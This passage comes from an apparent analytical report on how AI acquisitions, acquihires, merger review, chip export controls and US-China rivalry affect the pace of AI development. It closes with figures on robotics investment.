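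Cursor also nearly lost a supplier because of the takeover. OpenAI's contract let it withdraw after a change of ownership, and on August 28 it announced it would stop supplying models on November 12. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI blamed earlier contract violations by Musk's companies and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI later postponed the date, and in early December it agreed to keep supplying the tool (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

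The deal probably sped up Cursor's research. In a later announcement quoted by PulseAugur, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. But Cursor got access to SpaceX's chips through the April partnership, four months before SpaceX owned the company. A contract to rent the chips might have helped about as much, although SpaceX may not have offered one on such terms without the option to buy Cursor.

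The effect on the whole industry is less clear, because SpaceX could have rented Cursor's share of the chips to another lab that might have used them just as well.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection was a start-up that trained large language models and offered a chatbot called Pi. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI lab. In June 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. Nine months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models.

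Inflection kept its technology and the chatbot, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling software to businesses. It stopped trying to build frontier models. Its former staff formed the core of a new division, Microsoft AI, which released a test version of its first language model trained entirely in-house in August 2025, 17 months after the deal. Microsoft was still relying heavily on OpenAI's models at the time.

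Whether the deal sped anything up depends on what Inflection would have done without it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) thought Inflection was unlikely to become a significant competitor alone, because Pi's user base was stagnating and the company had limited ability to raise the large sums it needed. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of the obstacles facing small AI firms. If the CMA was right, Microsoft gave the team the computing power it needed to continue. But Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than a year earlier, and the CMA's forecast is hard to test now that Inflection's staff have left.

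### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic took investment from Amazon and made a ten-year commitment to AWS, but kept its team and control of its Claude models. Google made a similar arrangement with Anthropic, although Google's Gemini models compete directly with Claude.

A cloud company's investment in an AI developer can create a rival instead of removing one. In 2023 Anthropic's revenue covered less than a tenth of its computing bill, so it could not have trained models at nearly the scale it did without outside money. Other investors might have supplied the money, but a cloud company could also supply scarce chips.

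A small stake in a rival gives a company slightly less reason to race against it, but a merger weakens that incentive much more. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic, each dollar of profit it took from Anthropic would cost it ten cents as a shareholder. In the worked example of a patent race, the expected wait for the invention would rise from about 1.4 years to 1.5 if each of two labs owned 10% of the other, and to 2.8 if both had a single owner.

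Dependence on an investor's chips could matter more. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, points out that a supplier may learn about a competing lab's plans through ordinary billing and contact with its board. Vaithyanathan also argues that fewer truly independent labs will emerge if the same three or four companies offer the fastest route to money and chips. Anthropic has reduced its dependence by renting from several suppliers, but a younger lab with one supplier would find this much harder.

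### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models and training data. On September 2, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $11.9 billion, plus up to $1.0 billion in shares to retain its employees (The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*). Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform has more than 18 million users and more than three million models. He promised that it would stay open to every model builder and that developers would not have to use Nvidia chips.

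Nvidia and Hugging Face expect to complete their deal in the first half of 2027, so it has not yet changed the product or the team. US Justice Department officials are asking whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Neither these questions nor the department's wider inquiry, which began under President Biden, is evidence of wrongdoing. The wider inquiry covers several other deals and whether Nvidia promised customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

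Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep the site open to many models, because companies that download open-weight models need chips to run them and will often use Nvidia's. It has much less reason to help those models run well on chips from AMD or Google. It could delay support for rival chips without removing any models from the site. If that weakened the rivals, Nvidia would face less pressure to improve its own chips. But Nvidia's engineers and computing capacity could also make the site more reliable and open models easier to run.

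### How a deal can speed up research

Deals help most clearly when they give skilled people resources they can't get elsewhere. Cursor needed chips, while Android, Google's phone operating system, needed a company that could finance and distribute it. Caminade and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that Android's maker had fewer than ten employees and was close to shutting down before Google bought it.

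Deals can also bring an existing technology to customers sooner. In December 2025 Nvidia paid about $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its top executives. By August 2026 Nvidia said a system using a Groq processor was in full production. Chip design usually takes longer than eight months, so Groq had probably done much of the design work before the deal. Nvidia's main contribution may have been its manufacturing and sales network.

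The prospect of a sale can also affect whether a start-up gets funded in the first place. Suppose investors are considering a $100 million investment in a new lab. They see a 5% chance that it will become an independent company worth $1.2 billion to them, and a 25% chance that a larger company will buy it for $200 million. The expected return is $60 million from independence plus $50 million from a sale, or $110 million, so the investment is worth making. If regulators stopped a quarter of such sales, the expected return would fall to $97.5 million and the investors would not fund the lab.

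Reverse acquihires can weaken this incentive, because nobody buys the investors' shares. Buyers have often paid investors in other ways, however. Caminade and colleagues cite research finding that investors did well from Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google's with the chatbot maker Character.AI and Meta's with Scale AI. But investors in Prompt AI reportedly did not recover all their money after Apple hired its staff. Employees are less well protected. In *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, Siegel Singh (2026) argues that talented people will avoid start-ups if the founders can leave with the best-paid staff and the rest get little.

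### How a deal can slow it down

If a merger puts two competing labs under one owner, the owner has less reason to hurry, as in the worked example of a race, and may close one of two similar projects. A killer acquisition is the purchase of a potential rival to end its competing project. A buyer may instead give up its own project and rely on the one it bought.

A company that hires an AI start-up's researchers can remove a rival even if it only wants the talent. A licensed model can survive its makers' departure, but it soon loses its customers if nobody improves it. After the Microsoft deal, Inflection still had the right to use its technology but no longer competed at the frontier.

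After Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google and OpenAI ended their contracts with Scale because they feared that their proprietary information would reach Meta, according to Siegel Singh. Google had been Scale's largest client. Scale's customers had to find other suppliers and move unfinished projects to them. Scale cut about 14% of its workforce a month after the deal.

This probably harmed Scale more than it harmed AI development. Other companies sold similar data services and had strong reasons to expand, so customers mostly lost only the time it took to switch. The same conflict of interest would be far more serious at a supplier that customers could not replace within months, such as a maker of advanced chips or memory.

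Large companies might also hire researchers mainly to keep them from rivals. US Federal Trade Commissioner Mark Meador raised this possibility, known as talent hoarding. Caminade and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which the harm depends on how much the start-up would have achieved alone and how badly the buyer uses its people. Both are hard to observe, and a team may accomplish little after a deal for reasons unrelated to the buyer's intentions.

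### Killer acquisitions in the drug industry

The best-known evidence comes from drug companies. *Killer Acquisitions*, by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021), followed more than 16,000 drug projects at more than 4,000 companies. The study classed an acquired project as overlapping if it treated the same kind of disease by the same biological mechanism as one of the buyer's drugs or projects, then compared these projects with others that drug companies had bought.

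Buyers were 23.4% less likely to continue developing the overlapping projects. The gap was especially large when the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its patents, as one would expect if it was protecting existing profits. To estimate how many deals were killer acquisitions, the three economists assumed that killer acquirers never continued the project and that other buyers continued overlapping projects at the normal rate. On those assumptions, 23.4% of overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases made up a little under a quarter of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3% of the total. Other assumptions raised the figure to 7.4%.

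The economists found little sign that buyers had dropped the projects to put the researchers to better use. Fewer than a quarter of the acquired companies' inventors went on to work for the buyer.

That last result is also the main reason to be cautious about applying the study to AI. A drug company that buys a patent can stop anyone from developing the drug, even after all its inventors have left. In a reverse acquihire, the buyer takes the people and usually leaves the start-up free to license its technology to others. *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) describes a panel at which the Harvard economist Christopher Stanton made a similar point and added that studies of technology companies have found that acquisitions spread new products more widely.

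Killer acquisitions could still be more or less common in AI than in drugs. AI companies can't rely on patents to keep a rival method off the market, so ending a single project does less to prevent competition. But an AI project often depends on a few people who understand it, and a competitor can stop it by hiring them without buying the company. The drug figure shows that some buyers do end competing projects, but it isn't a reliable estimate for AI.

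### Hard-disk mergers and departing staff

In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (2020), Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake studied how the hard-disk industry shrank from about a dozen global producers to three between 1996 and 2016. They built a model in which firms could invest in better drives, leave the industry or buy one another, and fitted it to the industry's history. They found that innovation increases with the number of competitors up to three, then levels off.

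They then ran the model under different merger rules. Blocking more mergers kept more competitors in the market, but it also took away the price a struggling firm could hope to get for its business, so firms had less reason to stay and invest. The best balance was close to the usual rule of thumb, under which authorities block a merger once three or fewer firms remain.

If the same pattern held in AI, a merger between two of five similar frontier labs would slow research much less than one between two of the last three. But hard disks were a mature product with falling demand in much of the market, while AI companies' sales are growing very fast and start-ups are still entering. Some labs also share investors and chip suppliers, so counting them may overstate the number of independent rivals. The result is more useful as a warning against assuming that every merger harms innovation or that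 the number of rivals doesn't matter.

Evidence on acquihires is mostly about whether people stay. Stanton told the panel that acquihired employees are about 25% more likely to leave in a given year than those the buyer hires directly. If 12% of direct hires left each year, for example, 15% of acquihired employees would leave. J. Daniel Kim (2018), in *Predictable Exodus*, found a much larger gap in US Census data on high-tech start-ups. About a third of acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of ordinary hires.

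The difference may arise because workers in a full acquisition have little choice about their new employer, while a buyer in a reverse acquihire can choose whom to recruit. Kim also found that acquired workers who left were more likely to start companies, some of which competed with the buyer. These departures disrupt the buyer's work, but they limit its ability to hoard talent and can spread ideas to new firms.

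Neither figure measures research output or comes from a study of frontier AI labs. AI acquihires are also few and recent. Because companies choose which teams to hire, a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the deal with the effects of whatever made the team attractive or willing to leave.

### Why merger control often misses these deals

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, US companies must notify the government before completing most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million (Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026)). They must then wait while officials decide whether to investigate. Microsoft paid almost five times today's threshold for Inflection, and Nvidia paid about 150 times that threshold for Groq. Such deals therefore fell outside the usual process for reasons other than size.

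The rules apply to purchases of "assets or stock". A company that hires a start-up's staff buys neither, and officials usually don't count a non-exclusive licence as an asset because the seller can sell the same licence to others. The Clayton Act, which lets the government challenge harmful mergers of any size, also covers purchases of stock and assets. So a company can get most of what made a start-up valuable without triggering a merger review.

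Filing rules can also influence which deals companies make. In the drug study, purchases of overlapping projects were unusually common just below the HSR threshold, where buyers did not have to report them. It is not known whether AI companies choose reverse acquihires for the same reason, but the Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia arranged the Groq deal to avoid a merger review.

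In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how" acquihires work and might issue guidance. He also said no single rule determines when an acquihire becomes an acquisition, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). Omar Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called acquihires a "red flag". The director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition has suggested treating people as assets under the filing rules. That proposal would face serious legal difficulty because the Clayton Act declares that labour is not a commodity.

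In February 2026 the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to both agencies, calling these deals "de facto mergers" and urging the agencies to block or reverse any that harmed competition. Reversing a deal would be difficult because a court cannot easily make researchers return to a start-up they have left.

The UK has broader powers, because the CMA can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, even without control. It treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger and cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so the later changes to their partnership did not create a new merger for the CMA to review.

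Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside the CMA's jurisdiction because, in 2024, Anthropic's UK revenue did not exceed £70 million and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant UK market. A test based on current sales can easily miss a lab whose importance lies in the models it may build later. Two years later, Anthropic earned $17 billion in one quarter.

Vaithyanathan counts eight transactions between leading AI labs and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, and nearly all fell outside merger law. Brazil, however, ordered a review of the deal between Microsoft and Inflection on the ground that it amounted to an acquisition. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to report acquisitions. Lawyers at the panel expected this to cover acquihires, but the requirement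 to report a deal does not give regulators the power to stop it.

### The argument that reviews slow start-ups down

ACT | The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) argues that longer reviews would do more harm than good. It says acquisitions account for more than 90% of start-up exits, and that major US merger investigations took an average of 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016. Delay can be harmful in AI because a model may lose nearly all its market value within a year. A start-up waiting for approval may also struggle to recruit, raise money or buy chips.

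The association also points to Verisk, a data company that abandoned its purchase of the software firm AccuLynx in December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the companies' deadline. Another of its examples is GRAIL, a cancer-testing company whose clinical trial failed after regulators forced the biotech firm Illumina to sell it. That example is weaker because a change of owner does not explain why a test fails.

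The association has an interest in the outcome. It presents itself as the voice of small software companies, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of its funding. Apple buys start-ups and has hired a start-up's team. The figures on review times come from Dechert, a law firm that advises merging companies. Venture capital investors also gain when start-ups are easier to sell. The panel that mostly dismissed concerns about acquihires included a Google economist and two lawyers from firms that advise on such deals. These interests are a reason to check which deals the figures describe, though they don't make the argument wrong.

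The 12.3-month average covers only significant investigations. Most deals that companies report pass after an initial wait of about 30 days, so a typical AI start-up would not face a year's delay. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor less than two months after using its option. The argument is stronger on uncertainty, because a buyer can't know in advance whether its deal will be among the few that take a year. A reverse acquihire avoids that risk, so stricter review of ordinary acquisitions could push more buyers towards deals that leave employees behind.

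## International competition between firms and states

Governments decide which chips may cross their borders and which mergers may go ahead. Nvidia designs its H200 AI chip in California and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, but a Chinese lab needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to import one. Such restrictions slow some developers and give others a reason to hurry, so their effect on the overall pace isn't obvious.

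### Five ways globalisation affects the pace

A larger market raises the reward for research. Suppose a new chip costs $8 billion to develop and would earn $6 billion at home and $3 billion abroad. A company that can sell it in both markets makes a profit of $1 billion, while one that can sell it only at home won't develop it.

Trade also lowers costs because companies can specialise. TSMC prints its circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and much of the memory in AI chips comes from South Korea. Each supplier spreads the cost of its factories and research over customers around the world. Exports of the goods that AI depends on doubled from $1.9 trillion in 2014 to $3.8 trillion in 2025, according to The Asset's *AI rewires trade* (2026).

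Researchers and published ideas cross borders too. Google researchers published the Transformer architecture in 2017, and labs around the world have built on it without having to repeat the original research.

Foreign rivals add to whatever pressure firms already face from domestic ones. The American labs were competing hard with each other before DeepSeek released R1, so its release probably put less pressure on them than it would have put on a monopolist.

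Governments subsidise their own firms or shield them from foreign ones. In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it recently created a state venture fund of about $138 billion for AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race*. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two models of Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the think tank IFP.

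Large markets, specialised suppliers and the spread of ideas depend on openness, while foreign pressure and state support come from rivalry. A trade restriction can therefore weaken some of these effects and strengthen others.

| Effect | Comes from | Likely result of a ban on chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Larger market | Openness | Chipmakers lose customers |
| Specialised suppliers | Openness | The banned country has to build its own, less efficient supply chain |
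| Spread of people and ideas | Openness | Little direct change, though labs may become more secretive |
| Pressure from foreign rivals | Rivalry | Weaker while the rivals lack chips, stronger if they find substitutes |
| Subsidy and protection | Rivalry | The banned country spends more on its own chipmakers |

Trade protection can slow development as well as speed it up. If Beijing keeps Nvidia out of China, Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, gains customers who help pay for its next design. But Chinese labs then have to train their models on worse or fewer chips.

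### The United States and China compared

The United States has far more compute than China. In the table, the figures for national shares and data centres come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, chip output from Epoch AI's report about Huawei, investment from King's College London, and model scores from Epoch AI's spring 2026 dataset.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
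| AI chip output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) |
| Capacity of a large data centre | 100 (SpaceX's Colossus 2) | 7 (Huawei's Horinger site) |
| Private investment | About 12 | 1 |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, April 2026 | 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 152 (Kimi K2.6) |

The rows for data centres and investment give ratios, not amounts. State funding narrows the investment gap somewhat, but the $138 billion fund is only about two thirds of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026.

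China's share of the world's compute depends on which chips one counts. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had supplied 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, and including these would raise the share to roughly 8%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because China's infrastructure is so opaque.

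Even so, no plausible correction brings China close to parity in compute. The gap in model scores is much smaller. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, Kimi K2.6 trails GPT-5.5 Pro by a little under seven months of progress.

### How far open-weight models lag

Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind the best closed models is a rough measure of China's lag. Estimates of this lag vary with the skill tested and the method used.

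| What the comparison covers | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, by the UK's AI Security Institute | 4–7 months | August 2026 |
| Furniture assembly from images | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, by Epoch AI | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

Epoch AI's figures come from its *Open-weight models*, and the British figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The general lag grew slightly between October and May. The lags reported later are longer, but they cover different skills, so they don't show that the general lag kept growing.

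The four-month figure may be too low. Over the same period the average gap was eight points, which would normally take the leaders about seven months to cover. The lag also looks shorter on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Tuning to the public tests probably explains part of the difference, but the private tests may also cover skills at which open models are worse.

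These comparisons leave out models that labs use internally before release. If American labs hold back finished models longer than Chinese labs do, the real lag is longer than measured.

### Do followers advance more cheaply than leaders?

A lab that learns from the leading labs which methods work can skip many failed experiments. It should therefore spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs than they do. MiniMax and Z.ai have disclosed spending figures that can be used to test this prediction.

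MiniMax fits the prediction, since its share was more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic also accused Chinese developers of collecting roughly 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. Z.ai's share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which might be a sign of distillation, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. MiniMax's lead over the others also largely disappears when its video models are excluded.

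The test would also fail to detect savings by a follower that halved both its experiments and its final training runs. Its share would stay the same, although it would be advancing at half the cost.

Training compute offers a more direct comparison. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 had scored 150 nearly six months earlier, with an estimated 11 times as much training compute. If better algorithms make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, six months of general progress would explain only about a 1.8-fold reduction in compute, leaving a roughly sixfold reduction unexplained.

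This could be because followers learn from the leaders or because they tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI also labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Leaders vary widely in efficiency too. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with perhaps 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, so a follower can look very efficient when compared with an inefficient leader. Following probably takes less compute than leading, but these figures don't show how much less.

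### What US export controls restrict

The United States began restricting advanced chip sales to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. It also restricts sales of the machines that make these chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had approved for China. Since January 2026 officials have considered applications one by one. They approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

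In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips would be located (BIS, 2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to supply Chinese companies with "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on:

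H200: about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold is low. Operators can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt. The rule also exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

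Beijing limits imports as well. By August it was letting in Nvidia's H200 chips case by case. Each company could buy up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

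### Evidence that the controls slowed Chinese labs

Chinese labs clearly lack chips. In late October, a mainland seller quoted about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). If the labs had lacked only money, the price probably would not have risen so far. However, this is a single quote, and memory prices had also risen worldwide.

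SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that training on Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that the lab still ran its existing models mostly on Western hardware. Chinese developers prefer Western chips partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

Huawei can't easily make up the shortage. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied entirely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

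The export controls explain only part of the gap in compute. China's leading AI firms earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic and attract less private investment, so they would have bought fewer chips even in an open market. Beijing's import limits also contributed to the recent shortage. If Beijing had released all the H200s in Hong Kong, China would have gained about as much computing power as Huawei produces in eight months.

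Smuggling weakens the controls. Epoch AI estimated its scale in two ways, by tracing chips that left legitimate supply chains and by counting sales on the Chinese black market. The two estimates overlapped and together implied that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

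Under the time-horizon model, Chinese labs should stay about the same distance behind American labs if their compute grows as fast, and fall further behind every year if it grows more slowly. China's share of world compute has been falling, and the lag on the general index lengthened from three months to four, but a one-month change is within the method's margin of error.

### Evidence that the controls spurred substitutes

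Scarce chips make efficient methods more valuable. SemiAnalysis lists two that Chinese companies adopted: handling many users' requests in one large batch, and using different chips to read prompts and write answers. American labs also have good reasons to use such methods, and can apply them to many more chips once they learn of them. A chip shortage in China could therefore slightly speed up the American labs it was supposed to protect.

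Chinese chip production has also grown. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and should make 1.5 million in 2026. In 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new computing power in China, at least on paper. To make up for its weaker chips, Huawei links 384 of them into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

Some of this growth relied on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled many such parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. China also wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls may have sped up a policy it would have followed anyway.

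The American debate is largely about whether selling Nvidia's chips to China would slow Huawei. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the export controls should stay. Supporters of sales hope Nvidia would take customers from Huawei, leaving it less money for research. Chinese experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, say American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips. But Beijing has restricted Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed them, so Huawei wouldn't necessarily lose many customers if Washington loosened its rules.

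The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs so far. The new methods and chips have made up for only part of the missing compute, and Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The effect on the world's leading models is probably small. Nvidia's Chinese sales in the October quarter equalled about 3% of its total revenue in the April quarter. When Beijing delayed import approvals in early 2026, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity from H200s to newer chips for American customers, according to IFP. Blocking a sale to China can therefore give American labs more chips while supply is short.

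### Europe and the Gulf states

The United States and China together account for about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022. Europe influences the pace of AI development most through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. Dutch export restrictions have kept these machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own until after 2030. The United States needed Dutch cooperation to impose this limit effectively.

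The Gulf states contribute money, energy and sites for data centres. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and in May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus. This makes American labs partly dependent on a region at risk of war. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment. The November rule also restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states, so the US government can still decide how many advanced chips they receive.

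### The dispute over the word "race"

American officials and some AI companies argue that slowing down would hand leadership to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) called the United States "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology" when it announced its November rule. Those who see a race can point to China's 2017 plan, its state funds and the small gap between its models and American ones. A long pause seems dangerous if a rival is only four to seven months behind.

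China's plan covers AI in general, including its use in factories, hospitals and public services. A government can want to lead in all of these areas without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything. Frontier labs also have an interest in the argument that China is trying to build such a system, because it is a reason not to regulate them.

The argument also assumes that the follower would keep its speed if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the follower's progress as the sum of two parts:

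monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. It shrinks as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn. Gan's follower starts six months behind, with a capability gap of 0.058. At first, diffusion adds 0.0062 a month to its capability and its own research adds 0.0014. At that combined rate, it would catch a leader that had stopped advancing in less than eight months, but it needs 12 because diffusion shrinks. Without diffusion, the same equation gives about 20 months.

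Gan took the assumption of 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With that assumption, the model implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, a share nobody has measured for China. The model is more useful for showing which factors affect how long a leader can slow down. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so a leader with a large advantage in chips can slow down for longer before the follower catches up. A leader that stopped for several years without an agreement would still lose its lead.

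Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, is among the critics who say that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and that talk of a race helps to create one. The best support for the first claim may be the 600,000 H200 chips left in storage in Hong Kong while Chinese companies were short of advanced chips. A government that thought it was months from a decisive technology would be unlikely to leave them there. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers than about the next year's models.

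This evidence has limits too. A country can accept a delay now to strengthen its position in a long contest, and a secret project might not show up in trade statistics. Chinese companies may also be more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

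The claim that rhetoric creates the contest has a precedent in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and called for the United States to build more. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. SemiAnalysis describes China cutting off rare earth minerals and magnets in response to American restrictions, which fits the idea that each side's measures provoke the other's. But China was responding to restrictions rather than rhetoric, and it had set its goal of leading the world in AI five years before the 2022 chip controls. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the rivalry would remain if politicians stopped calling it a race.

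Beijing's handling of the chips in Hong Kong would be better evidence than either side's speeches. If it sent most of them to one or two labs for very large training runs, the case that China is sprinting would be much stronger. If it kept them out of the mainland while Huawei's output was still small, that would suggest it was willing to give up speed for independence.

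## Investment, competition and takeovers in robotics

China has a small share of the world's AI compute, but it installed 59% of all new industrial robots in 2025, and its companies make nearly all humanoid robots. Besides chips, robot developers need motors, hands, recordings of physical work, and customers willing to let unfinished machines near their staff. Even with enough money, some of these take much longer to get than computing power.

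### Funding since 2023

The venture capital firm F-Prime tracks investment in robotics companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel. The table gives its figures from *State of Robotics* (2026), in billions of dollars.

| Segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids and robot foundation models | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 2.2 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Defence | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
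| Warehouses and logistics | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Factories, medicine, farming and other uses | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| All robotics | 8.5 | 19.9 | 20.4 |

The rows don't add up to the totals, partly because the table leaves out makers of sensors and other components. F-Prime also gives a lower figure of $0.9 billion for self-driving vehicles in 2025.

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on varied data to control robots across many tasks. F-Prime groups developers of these models with humanoid makers. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the humanoid robotics market* puts funding for humanoid companies alone at $4.3 billion between January 2025 and March 2026, including $1.3 billion in the first three months of 2026. That leaves about $3 billion for 2025, or half of F-Prime's combined figure. The split is rough because the two lists cover different companies and several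 humanoid makers train their own models.

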